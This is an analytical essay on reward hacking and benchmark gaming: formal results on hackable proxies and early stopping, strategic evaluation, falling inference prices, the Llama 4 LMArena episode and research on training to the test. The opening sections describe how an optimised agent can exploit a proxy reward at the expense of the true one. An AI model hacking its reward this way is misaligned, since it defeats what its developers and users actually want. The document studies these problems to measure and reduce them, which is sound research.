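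Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy gives a point for the attic only, it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The owner prefers the reverse, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It sometimes scores two outcomes equally when the owner prefers one of them, but it never reverses the owner's preference.

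This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time. The proxy gives the first policy 1 point and the second 0.9, while the owner values them at 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. Restricting the agent to policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help.

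A useful unhackable proxy exists for a finite list of policies under a mild condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) states in corrected form. The theorem doesn't help a developer find that proxy.

A hackable proxy may still be harmless in practice. The definition counts a dishwashing robot's proxy as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although no robot would find that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if optimisation reduces the true reward below that of the original policy. With the invented values of α and β above, quality would start to fall at d = 2.5, but hacking under this definition would begin only at d = 5.

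### Stopping early

Even if almost every proxy is hackable, a developer can limit how hard to optimise it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for a safe stopping point. They first ran 30,400 trials in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching paths, with randomly generated true rewards and proxies. In 19.3% of the trials, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased. Developers don't choose proxies at random, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice.

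The explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation, and the possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along that face. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, moving towards the face increases both, but moving along it can reduce the true reward.

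Suppose a developer knows that the true reward lies within 30° of the proxy. As long as training moves within 60° of the proxy's direction, it also moves within 90° of the true reward's direction, so the true reward can't fall. Karwowski and colleagues stop training when the next move would break that limit. In their experiments, stopping there prevented every drop but gave up 10 to 44% of the reward on average. The method also requires the developer to know how far the proxy could be from the true reward.

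### Specialising in the tested tasks

Developers can see which tasks a benchmark counts before deciding what to optimise. Even if no questions leak, they can put all their effort into those tasks. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The game resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a teacher who stops teaching creative thinking when the school pays for test skills, but here the evaluator doesn't even know all the tasks that matter.

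The model has these assumptions:

- There is a finite set of tasks, each with a weight for how much it matters to society.
- The evaluator and the developer each know only some of the tasks.
- The evaluator wants good performance across all of them, weighted by importance.
- The evaluator announces its scoring rule and how it will choose the test tasks, and the developer then picks the model it expects to score highest.
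- The score reflects true ability on the chosen tasks, so contamination plays no part.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve at anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list can guarantee the best result for society when the evaluator doesn't know every task.

Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep its list of tasks private and draw one at random. The developer's best response is then to do well on average across all the tasks it thinks might come up. Suppose an evaluator has tests in English and French but none in Swahili. If it publishes the list, the developer trains for those two languages. If it hides the list, a developer who suspects that Swahili is on it will train for Swahili too. Hiding the list thus makes use of the developer's wider knowledge. DARPA's speech contests, by contrast, hid only the recordings,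 and every team knew that the task was transcription.

How well the proposal works depends on what the developer guesses about the evaluation. If the developer expects to be tested on tasks in proportion to their importance, it builds the best model for society. But if it correctly guesses that the evaluator knows only two languages, keeping the tasks secret has no benefit.

A score from one random task is also very noisy. Testing k tasks divides the variance by roughly k, but it also shows the developer more of the list. After t rounds, the upper limit on the harm from specialising is proportional to:

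kt / (kt + number of tasks)

With 400 tasks and ten drawn each round, this reaches 20% of its maximum after ten rounds and 71% after a hundred. To counter the leak, the evaluator has to keep finding and filling gaps in its list, for instance by using users' reports of failures. The faster it does so, the more tasks it can safely reveal each round.

Truong and colleagues simulated the game with data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. They used the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills, and limited the evaluator's knowledge to tasks that required only skills from a set of four. A developer that knew about all eight skills and sampled enough tasks came close to the best result for society under random testing, but not under a published list. Over 200 rounds, the harm from specialising kept growing without corrections,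 but peaked and then declined with them.

The developer in this simulation follows the model's rules, so the results don't show how companies would respond. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to audit. Corrections may be slow. HELM, a collection run from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year. In the simulation, the worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which Truong and colleagues describe as the default for many benchmarks.

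## 2020 to 2026: the falling price of a given score

Developers can also compete by reaching an old score for less money. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020 and opened it to the general public in November 2021, at $60 per million tokens. GPT-3 scored about 42% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, Appenzeller (2024) calculated that three years later a customer could get the same score from a small Meta model for six cents per million tokens, a thousandth of the price. Appenzeller wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and has an interest in good news about costs. Researchers without that interest have also found steep falls, but their estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year.

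### Wright's law and the calendar

Economists have an older rule for falling costs. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that aircraft became cheaper to build as a factory built more of them. Wright's law holds that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output, meaning everything made so far, doubles:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

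Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the cost falls by 20%, so a factory that needs 100,000 hours of labour for its first aircraft needs 80,000 for the second, 64,000 for the fourth and 51,200 for the eighth.

Researchers usually plot AI prices against time, as the chip industry did with Moore's law, because providers publish prices and release dates. Wright's law relates price to cumulative output, which is harder to measure. Providers rarely say how many tokens they have generated, and since each new model is a different product, it isn't obvious whose output to count. While output grows at a steady percentage rate, the two methods give similar results, because both produce a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If demand stalled, prices would level off under Wright's law but keep falling under the trend over time.

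Practice at producing tokens probably explains little of the fall so far. If each doubling of cumulative output saves 20%, a tenfold fall every year requires just over ten doublings a year, or more than thousandfold growth. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

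### Fitting a line to the cheapest models

In 2025 Epoch AI published a widely cited set of estimates, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a threshold, such as the score GPT-4 got at its release.
2. List the models that reach the threshold, with their dates and prices.
3. Go through the list in date order and keep a model only if it is cheaper than every earlier one on the list.
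4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the remaining prices.
5. Convert the slope of the line into a yearly factor.

The line is ln(price) = a − b × years, so the price falls by a factor of e^b each year. For GPT-4's level on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the third step leaves six models. The prices combine the rates for input and output text, weighted three to one.

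| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls from $53 to $0.08, which gives Epoch AI's headline figure of a 40-fold drop per year. The actual first and last prices give about 27-fold per year. The price fell during the first 14 months and then hardly moved, so an exponential curve is only a rough summary. The threshold is also low, since GPT-4 got 33% on a test where guessing gets 25%, and the standard error of a score is about 3 points.

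Epoch AI repeated the exercise for 21 combinations of benchmark and threshold, and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The extreme figures come from short periods. The price of GPT-4o-level performance on the same science questions fell about 60-fold in seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12, based on a trend line through only four models. Converting that to a yearly rate requires assuming that the same pace would have continued for another five months.

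### Why a later estimate is so much lower

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year comes from a single equation for each benchmark:

ln(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) − c × years

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. Because the equation adjusts for the score, models that score 50% and 80% can both contribute to the estimate of c, the yearly trend. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

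Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score on GPQA-Diamond fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On a mock version of AIME, an American school mathematics contest, the yearly fall was 11.7-fold. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, it was 4.7-fold, but that estimate comes from only 13 data points, and the interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a price rise.

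They give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's. The first is that they measured the price of a whole test run, while Epoch AI measured the price per token. If a new model's tokens cost a tenth as much but it needs five times as many, the price per token falls tenfold but the cost of an answer falls only by half. Epoch AI compared the two measures for six of its trends, and where the gap was largest, the price fell 400-fold per token and 200-fold per test run. But it left out reasoning models, which write long passages of working before they answer and for which the two measures differ most.

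Gundlach and colleagues' second reason is that Epoch AI's data begin earlier and may have caught an unusually fast initial phase. This fits poorly with Epoch AI's results, in which prices fell fastest after January 2024. The median rate of decline rises from 50-fold to 200-fold a year when earlier prices are excluded. If the decline did slow, it probably slowed during 2025, since Epoch AI's data stop in February of that year and Gundlach and colleagues' data continue to November. Their third reason is that they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, which makes their estimate steadier but doesn't explain why it is lower.

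The level of the score seems to matter as much as any of these. When Gundlach and colleagues divided the GPQA-Diamond results into score bands, the price of a score fell 31-fold a year in the top band and only 1.7-fold in the bottom band. Epoch AI's thresholds were all records when a model first reached them, so its trend lines tend to begin when that performance is new and expensive. A single figure for how fast AI gets cheaper therefore obscures how much faster prices fall for recent record scores than for scores that dozens of models have matched for years.

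### Better algorithms, cheaper chips and thinner margins

Why prices fell matters for forecasting, because competition can lower them only to the cost of running the model, while technical improvements can keep reducing that cost.

To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Several companies usually sell access to the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than its costs. Prices for these models should therefore follow the technology. On GPQA-Diamond they fell 4.6-fold a year at a given score. Chips of a given performance got about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.4. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves 3.2 for algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data. The fall for all models was slightly larger than for open-weight ones, and they attribute that difference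 to competition. The three factors multiply to give the total:

| Benchmark | Total yearly fall | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The two benchmarks give similar estimates for algorithms but not for competition. The threefold figure for algorithms is less certain than this agreement suggests, because its confidence interval on GPQA-Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. It also applies only to the open-weight models with the best combinations of score and cost. When all open-weight models are included, the gain from algorithms on GPQA-Diamond disappears. Gundlach and colleagues think many developers were optimising for something else, such as speed.

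An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues separated out the effect of hardware more cleanly. They compared the prices of old and new models in mid-2025, when providers were running all of them on current chips. Depending on the method, the price of open-weight models at a given MMLU-Pro score fell 3-fold to 12-fold for each year between release dates. They argued that competition explained much of the 100-fold and 1,000-fold falls that others had reported. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking profit margins explained its own results.

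Much of the technical gain comes from running fewer parameters. Producing a token takes arithmetic with every active parameter, so a model with a tenth as many active parameters costs roughly a tenth as much to run. Appenzeller reports that by 2024 a model with 1 billion parameters could outperform the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, mainly because developers had trained it on far more text. Some newer designs, called mixtures of experts, use only part of the network for each token. Providers also store parameters less precisely, using 4 bits each instead of the earlier 16, which simplifies the arithmetic and reduces the amount of data to move.

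Developers also use distillation, in which they train a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. Someone must first pay for a large model that can do the task, so if laboratories stopped building costly new models, the price of existing abilities might soon fall more slowly.

### The newest result costs more

Suppose a result costs $1,000 today and its price falls sevenfold a year. After two years it would cost $1,000/49, or about $20. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of record-holding models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. At those rates, the cost of the newest result would rise from $1,000 to between $9,000 and $324,000 over the same two years. The range is wide partly because few models ever hold a record. The Gundlach data include seven record-holding points for GPQA-Diamond and five for each of the other two benchmarks.

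Record scores get more expensive to achieve because the best models are larger and write more before answering. Agents raise the cost further, since a single task can take them 20 to 100 turns, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a 2026 talk. The cost can rise even when the price per token stays the same. OpenAI's o1, its leading model in late 2024, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch, but produced far more tokens per question.

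Outsiders often don't know how much it cost to set a benchmark record. When OpenAI's o3 set a record on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles in December 2024, the organisers estimated that its most expensive setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle. By April 2025 they had raised their estimate for a cheaper setting from $20 to $200. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) noticed the change and presumed that the cost of the most expensive setting was also ten times higher than first estimated, at $30,000.

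Higher costs also affect testing. Running SWE-bench Verified once can cost thousands of dollars for some models, which is more than many university groups can spend on a single result. Reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt huge numbers of similar tasks, so Gundlach and colleagues expect that when evaluation is expensive, training will be too.

On some benchmarks, though, extra spending had little to do with progress. About half of the improvement on GPQA-Diamond was associated with higher spending, but on the other two benchmarks record scores rose only 12% and 14% faster than cost-adjusted scores. A model that cost $0.10 to run on the mock AIME did about as well as a $1.00 model had three months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helped most on mathematics and coding, where it can improve a model without making each run more expensive.

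In June 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) began reporting the average cost of completing one task in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. Its figures for that month show how steeply the price rises near the top:

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 |
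| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 |

Two record-holders of 2026 cost less than the models they displaced. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 took first place on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles, with 85.0% at $1.87 per puzzle. The previous leader had scored 84.6% at $13.62. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index at a cost per task 26% below Fable 5's, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). Opus 5 appeared about six weeks after Fable 5. The leads of 0.4 points and 1 point are too small to count as real advances in ability, and are better read as further examples of an existing score getting cheaper.

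### Does the burden last?

Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how much these costs will hold AI back. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord notes that a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but if a better answer needs 30 times as many inference tokens, someone has to pay for them every time.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to use longer reasoning well. The evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much computing power for inference raised the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is roughly half the first, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much computing power. A chart for o3 fits this, with a rise from 26%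 to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in computing power.

Such increases were affordable while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training. Ord thought that by late 2025 it was approaching the cost of the rest of training, and that another tenfold increase would multiply the total training cost by more than five. Developers would then have to rely on longer reasoning, which adds to the cost each time the model is used.

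A second essay by Ord, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), compares the cost of AI agents with that of human programmers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a human would need. Ord divided the model's cost for such a task by its length to get an hourly rate. The models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their most economical task lengths, compared with about $120 for a human programmer, but much more near the limits of their ability. GPT-5's rate rose from $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks to $120 for two-hour ones, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of an hour and a half.

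Models that could do longer tasks also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord calls this moderate evidence that costs are rising exponentially, but notes that it comes from a handful of models on one chart, compared with each other rather than across release dates. He adds that METR may have overestimated OpenAI's prices by several times, in which case o3 was no more expensive than a programmer.

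Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that hard tasks are expensive at first but don't stay that way. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, at roughly a third of the cost, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year. Each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much, so a chart of token prices would have shown a rise. If the cost of a given ability falls tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it costs $500 two years later.

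Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts and has probably improved its training methods since. This is a fair objection to Ord's forecast about training, but a company still pays for inference with every use.

Ord had already written that users would need to wait for costs to come down. At o3's $350 an hour, with prices falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year, matching the programmer's $120 would take six to eight months, a short delay that supports Epoch AI's position. But if a later model cost 30 times as much as a person when it first managed some longer task, the wait would be a year and a half to two years. Ord's conclusion that practical use will fall further behind METR's trend therefore holds only if the cost of new abilities, relative to human wages, keeps rising faster than later price falls can offset. The data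 on record-holders up to November 2025 suggest this is happening, but they measure the cost of running benchmarks, not the cost of doing jobs.

### A small model tuned to the test

All of these curves are based on the assumption that two models with the same score are equally good. If a developer tunes a small model to a benchmark, the model can reach the threshold without the ability the score is supposed to measure. The third step of Epoch AI's method makes this problem worse, because one cheap model that barely qualifies is enough to set the price, even if many better models cost more.

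Suppose a model 10 points weaker normally costs a fifth as much, and the true price of some ability falls fivefold in a year. If this year's small models gain 10 points from tuning to the benchmark and last year's gained none, the measured price falls 25-fold. If both years' models had gained 10 points, the measured price would be lower in both years but would still fall fivefold. Gaming therefore exaggerates the fall only if it increases over time or is more common among later, cheaper models. Epoch AI reports that using knowledge of benchmarks to guide training seems to have become more common since 2024, the period in which its measured prices fell fastest.

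Microsoft's Phi 4, a small model, is the last and cheapest entry on 9 of Epoch AI's 21 lines, all of them for tests with fixed answers. It beat GPT-4 Turbo on science questions and mathematics at less than a hundredth of the price. But it did not reach GPT-4 Turbo's level on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. This doesn't prove that Microsoft tuned Phi 4 to the tests, because people also vote on style and general knowledge, and a small model may be better at mathematics than at conversation. Either way, a buyer who expected Phi 4 to be as useful as GPT-4 Turbo because of its test scores would have been too optimistic.

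Gaming can't account for the whole fall. Chatbot Arena has no answer key to memorise, though developers can try to please its voters in other ways. By the same method, the price of GPT-4's level there fell almost 80-fold a year, faster than on the science questions. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* uses WeirdML, a little-known set of 19 unusual programming tasks, and measures what each attempt cost. Matching GPT-4's result cost about $0.60 per task with the 2023 model and later $0.0014 with an open-weight one. Halving every two months is a 64-fold fall per year, well above the estimate of Gundlach and colleagues, and few developers would probably have bothered to tune their models for this test.

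*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates a related quantity, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given score. The estimate is 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages the score levels, and estimates for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Its author agreed with a commenter that tuning and contamination of later models are important limitations.

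Epoch AI wrote in 2026 that its 2025 price series was probably unusually vulnerable to both problems. It added that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. It now relies on the lower estimate, a 5-fold to 10-fold fall in price each year, and says that even this may be partly an artefact of the tests.

Measuring a price over several years requires a fixed standard of performance, but the longer a test serves as that standard, the more time developers have to train for it. New questions would reduce the resulting bias but interrupt the series. Artificial Analysis replaced or removed four of the benchmarks in its index in June 2026 and had changed the set again by November, so a score of 60 on one version is not equivalent to 60 on the next. Its *AI Trends* page now tracks cost per task against a separate scale that statistically combines results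 from many tests.

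## 2023 to 2026: leaderboards become sales material

Chatbot Arena scores models against each other instead of against an answer key, so it can take new questions every day and still keep one continuous scale. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site, which later became LMArena, according to Contrary Research's profile of the company behind it.

### From votes to ratings

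*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor types a prompt and gets two answers side by side, from models the site chooses. The visitor picks the better answer, calls a tie or rejects both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name can't sway it.

Simply counting wins would favour a model that had mostly met weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every competitor a strength:

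chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A program finds the strengths that make all the recorded votes most probable. The site converts them to a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the strength. If A scores 1400 and B scores 1300, A is 10^(100/400), or 1.78, times as strong, and its chance of winning is 1.78/2.78, or 64%. A 20-point lead gives only a 53% chance. The formula also covers models that have never been compared directly. If B leads C by another 100 points, A should beat C 76% of the time.

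Exam-style benchmarks had little in common with how people used chatbots, and the Arena filled that gap. By 2025 it was the standard place to compare chatbots, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The top companies competed for first place, which Google took on November 14, 2024, lost to OpenAI on November 20, and regained the next day. Reiter, in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, writes that high positions were by then "worth real money (especially from investors)". This is an academic's opinion, given without figures, but companies behaved as if it were true.

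### Llama 4

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models. The launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reports that "an experimental chat version" of the larger one, Maverick, scored 1417 on LMArena. That version ranked second, but it was not the model Meta had released for download.

People who tried the released model soon noticed that it did worse elsewhere. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the votes for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. LMArena then tested the released model separately, and it came 32nd.

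That rank makes the released model, which Meta had advertised with a different model's score, look worse than it was. The Decoder points out that many models' scores were nearly equal, and that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic. On a separate index that combines many benchmarks, Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

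The Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters, and changed its policies. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets, and blamed the models' uneven quality on services that were still setting them up.

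In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His statement and Al-Dahle's denial could both be true, since a company can pick the best model for each test without seeing any questions. LeCun also said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun had fallen out with the company, so his account of its motives should be read with some caution. Meta did create a new AI laboratory in 2025 and spent billions of dollars on it. When the laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported good benchmark scores but added that independent experts still had to confirm them, and reminded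 readers of Llama 4.

### The best of 27

Meta had also tested many other versions. Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find models that companies were testing privately, they used a program to collect another 5,800 battles and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for image tasks.

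A developer could test all its variants on the Arena, release one and leave the other scores unpublished. Baidu had needed extra accounts to run more tests than ImageNet's rules allowed, but companies could do something similar on the Arena with the operators' help.

Suppose that 27 variants are equally good and that the Arena measures each with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer's rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A standard error of 10 points is realistic because about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents would produce it.

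Singh and colleagues tried this themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling the operators. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer can exploit noise by publishing only its highest score.

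LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report the result of their simulation as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replies that such figures depend entirely on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. The method used above for 27 variants gives about 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible, and luck alone is very unlikely to add 100 points.

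The error also shrinks as new votes arrive. If a developer picks a variant based on 1,200 votes and its score is 20 points too high, another 2,000 votes will reduce the excess to 20 × 1,200/3,200, or 7.5 points. LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. But the developer may already have announced the higher score by then.

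Variants usually differ in quality as well. Suppose their true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The top scorer of 27 will then, on average, score 28 points above the mean, and half of that lead will be real. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model. But "best" here means preferred by Arena visitors, and the Llama 4 battles suggest that visitors partly reward length and emoticons.

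The two sides also disagree about access. LMArena says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that Cohere, where several of the paper's researchers work, had nine models tested before release in early 2025. But it also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests this had not been clear. Willison complained that LMArena's first reply avoided the main issue, which was that companies could choose their highest score and hide the rest.

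Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and its staff began the investigation because they thought the site was showing their model too rarely. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) lists the Arena's sponsors in its acknowledgments, including Google and Microsoft, which also sell models, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### Who gets the votes

Every battle also gives developers training data, because a company that runs its own model sees all the prompts that visitors send to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of all battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the small company Reka. LMArena replies that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience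 for visitors, and that open models made up 40.9% of the total. The paper's own count is close to that, at 38.6%, if fully open-source models are added to the open-weight ones.

Old prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. In the traffic sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Visitors' interests are also narrow. A released sample of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer.

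To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different data mixtures. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, where GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
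| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the result doesn't show that a model's Arena score would rise as much. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but a correlation among existing models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of data.

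Removing models from the Arena can also distort its rankings. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each model's strength stays constant, but the mix of prompts has changed. The share in languages other than English rose from about 24% to 44% between April 2023 and January 2025. If the site retires a multilingual model early, its rating stays based on mostly English battles, and it has no chance to improve that rating. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models with a changing mix of tasks, retiring one halfway through also changed the ranking of the others. They found that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. It had done this to 88 to 89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones.

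### Practising for the kind of question

A developer can also prepare for a benchmark by training on similar tasks, without using any of its questions. For a multiple-choice test, the developer can add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from contamination and don't regard it as cheating. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, held at 2,340 metres, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers of later Games didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

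They examined 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Around November 2023, developers had begun to report practices such as adding sample instructions and answers to the main training data. The researchers therefore compared models from before and after that month, using this equation:

accuracy = chance level + α × (log of training compute above a threshold) + θ × (1 if newer, 0 if older)

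Newer models outscored older ones trained with the same amount of computing power by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a grade-school maths test. Every model then received the same extra training on related material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. After this training, both leads shrank to half a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

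Contamination might have produced the same pattern if the newer models had memorised questions. To check, the researchers asked the same questions in two formats. In one, the model sees the four options and picks a letter. In the other, it isn't shown the options, and its answer is the one to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The table gives the newer models' lead, in percentage points, on MMLU, ARC (school-level questions) and HellaSwag (common sense).

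| Test | Without a list of options | Picking a letter | Picking a letter, after equal extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models led only when they had to pick a letter. If they had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats, so they had mainly become better at multiple-choice tests. The researchers also reproduced the effect by giving the extra training to only some of the older models, which put those models 9 points ahead of the others on MMLU and 22 ahead on GSM8K.

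Equal preparation also changes comparisons between companies. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and a third family, Pythia, did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three performed about equally well for the computing power used to train them. The apparent gain in accuracy since November 2023, for a given amount of training, shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

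The newer models' scores are still useful. Someone who needs a model to solve maths problems benefits if the developer has already trained it on similar ones. The newer models were also often smaller for the same training effort, and so cheaper to run. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion. But the results undermine the claim that a higher score shows a better training method, at least for models of that period and size.

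### One model, several scores

Two honest testers can get different scores for the same model because they can run the same benchmark in different ways. Epoch AI compared four software packages that run GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and found that they word the instructions differently and allow different amounts of randomness in the answers. When it tried various settings on one OpenAI model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

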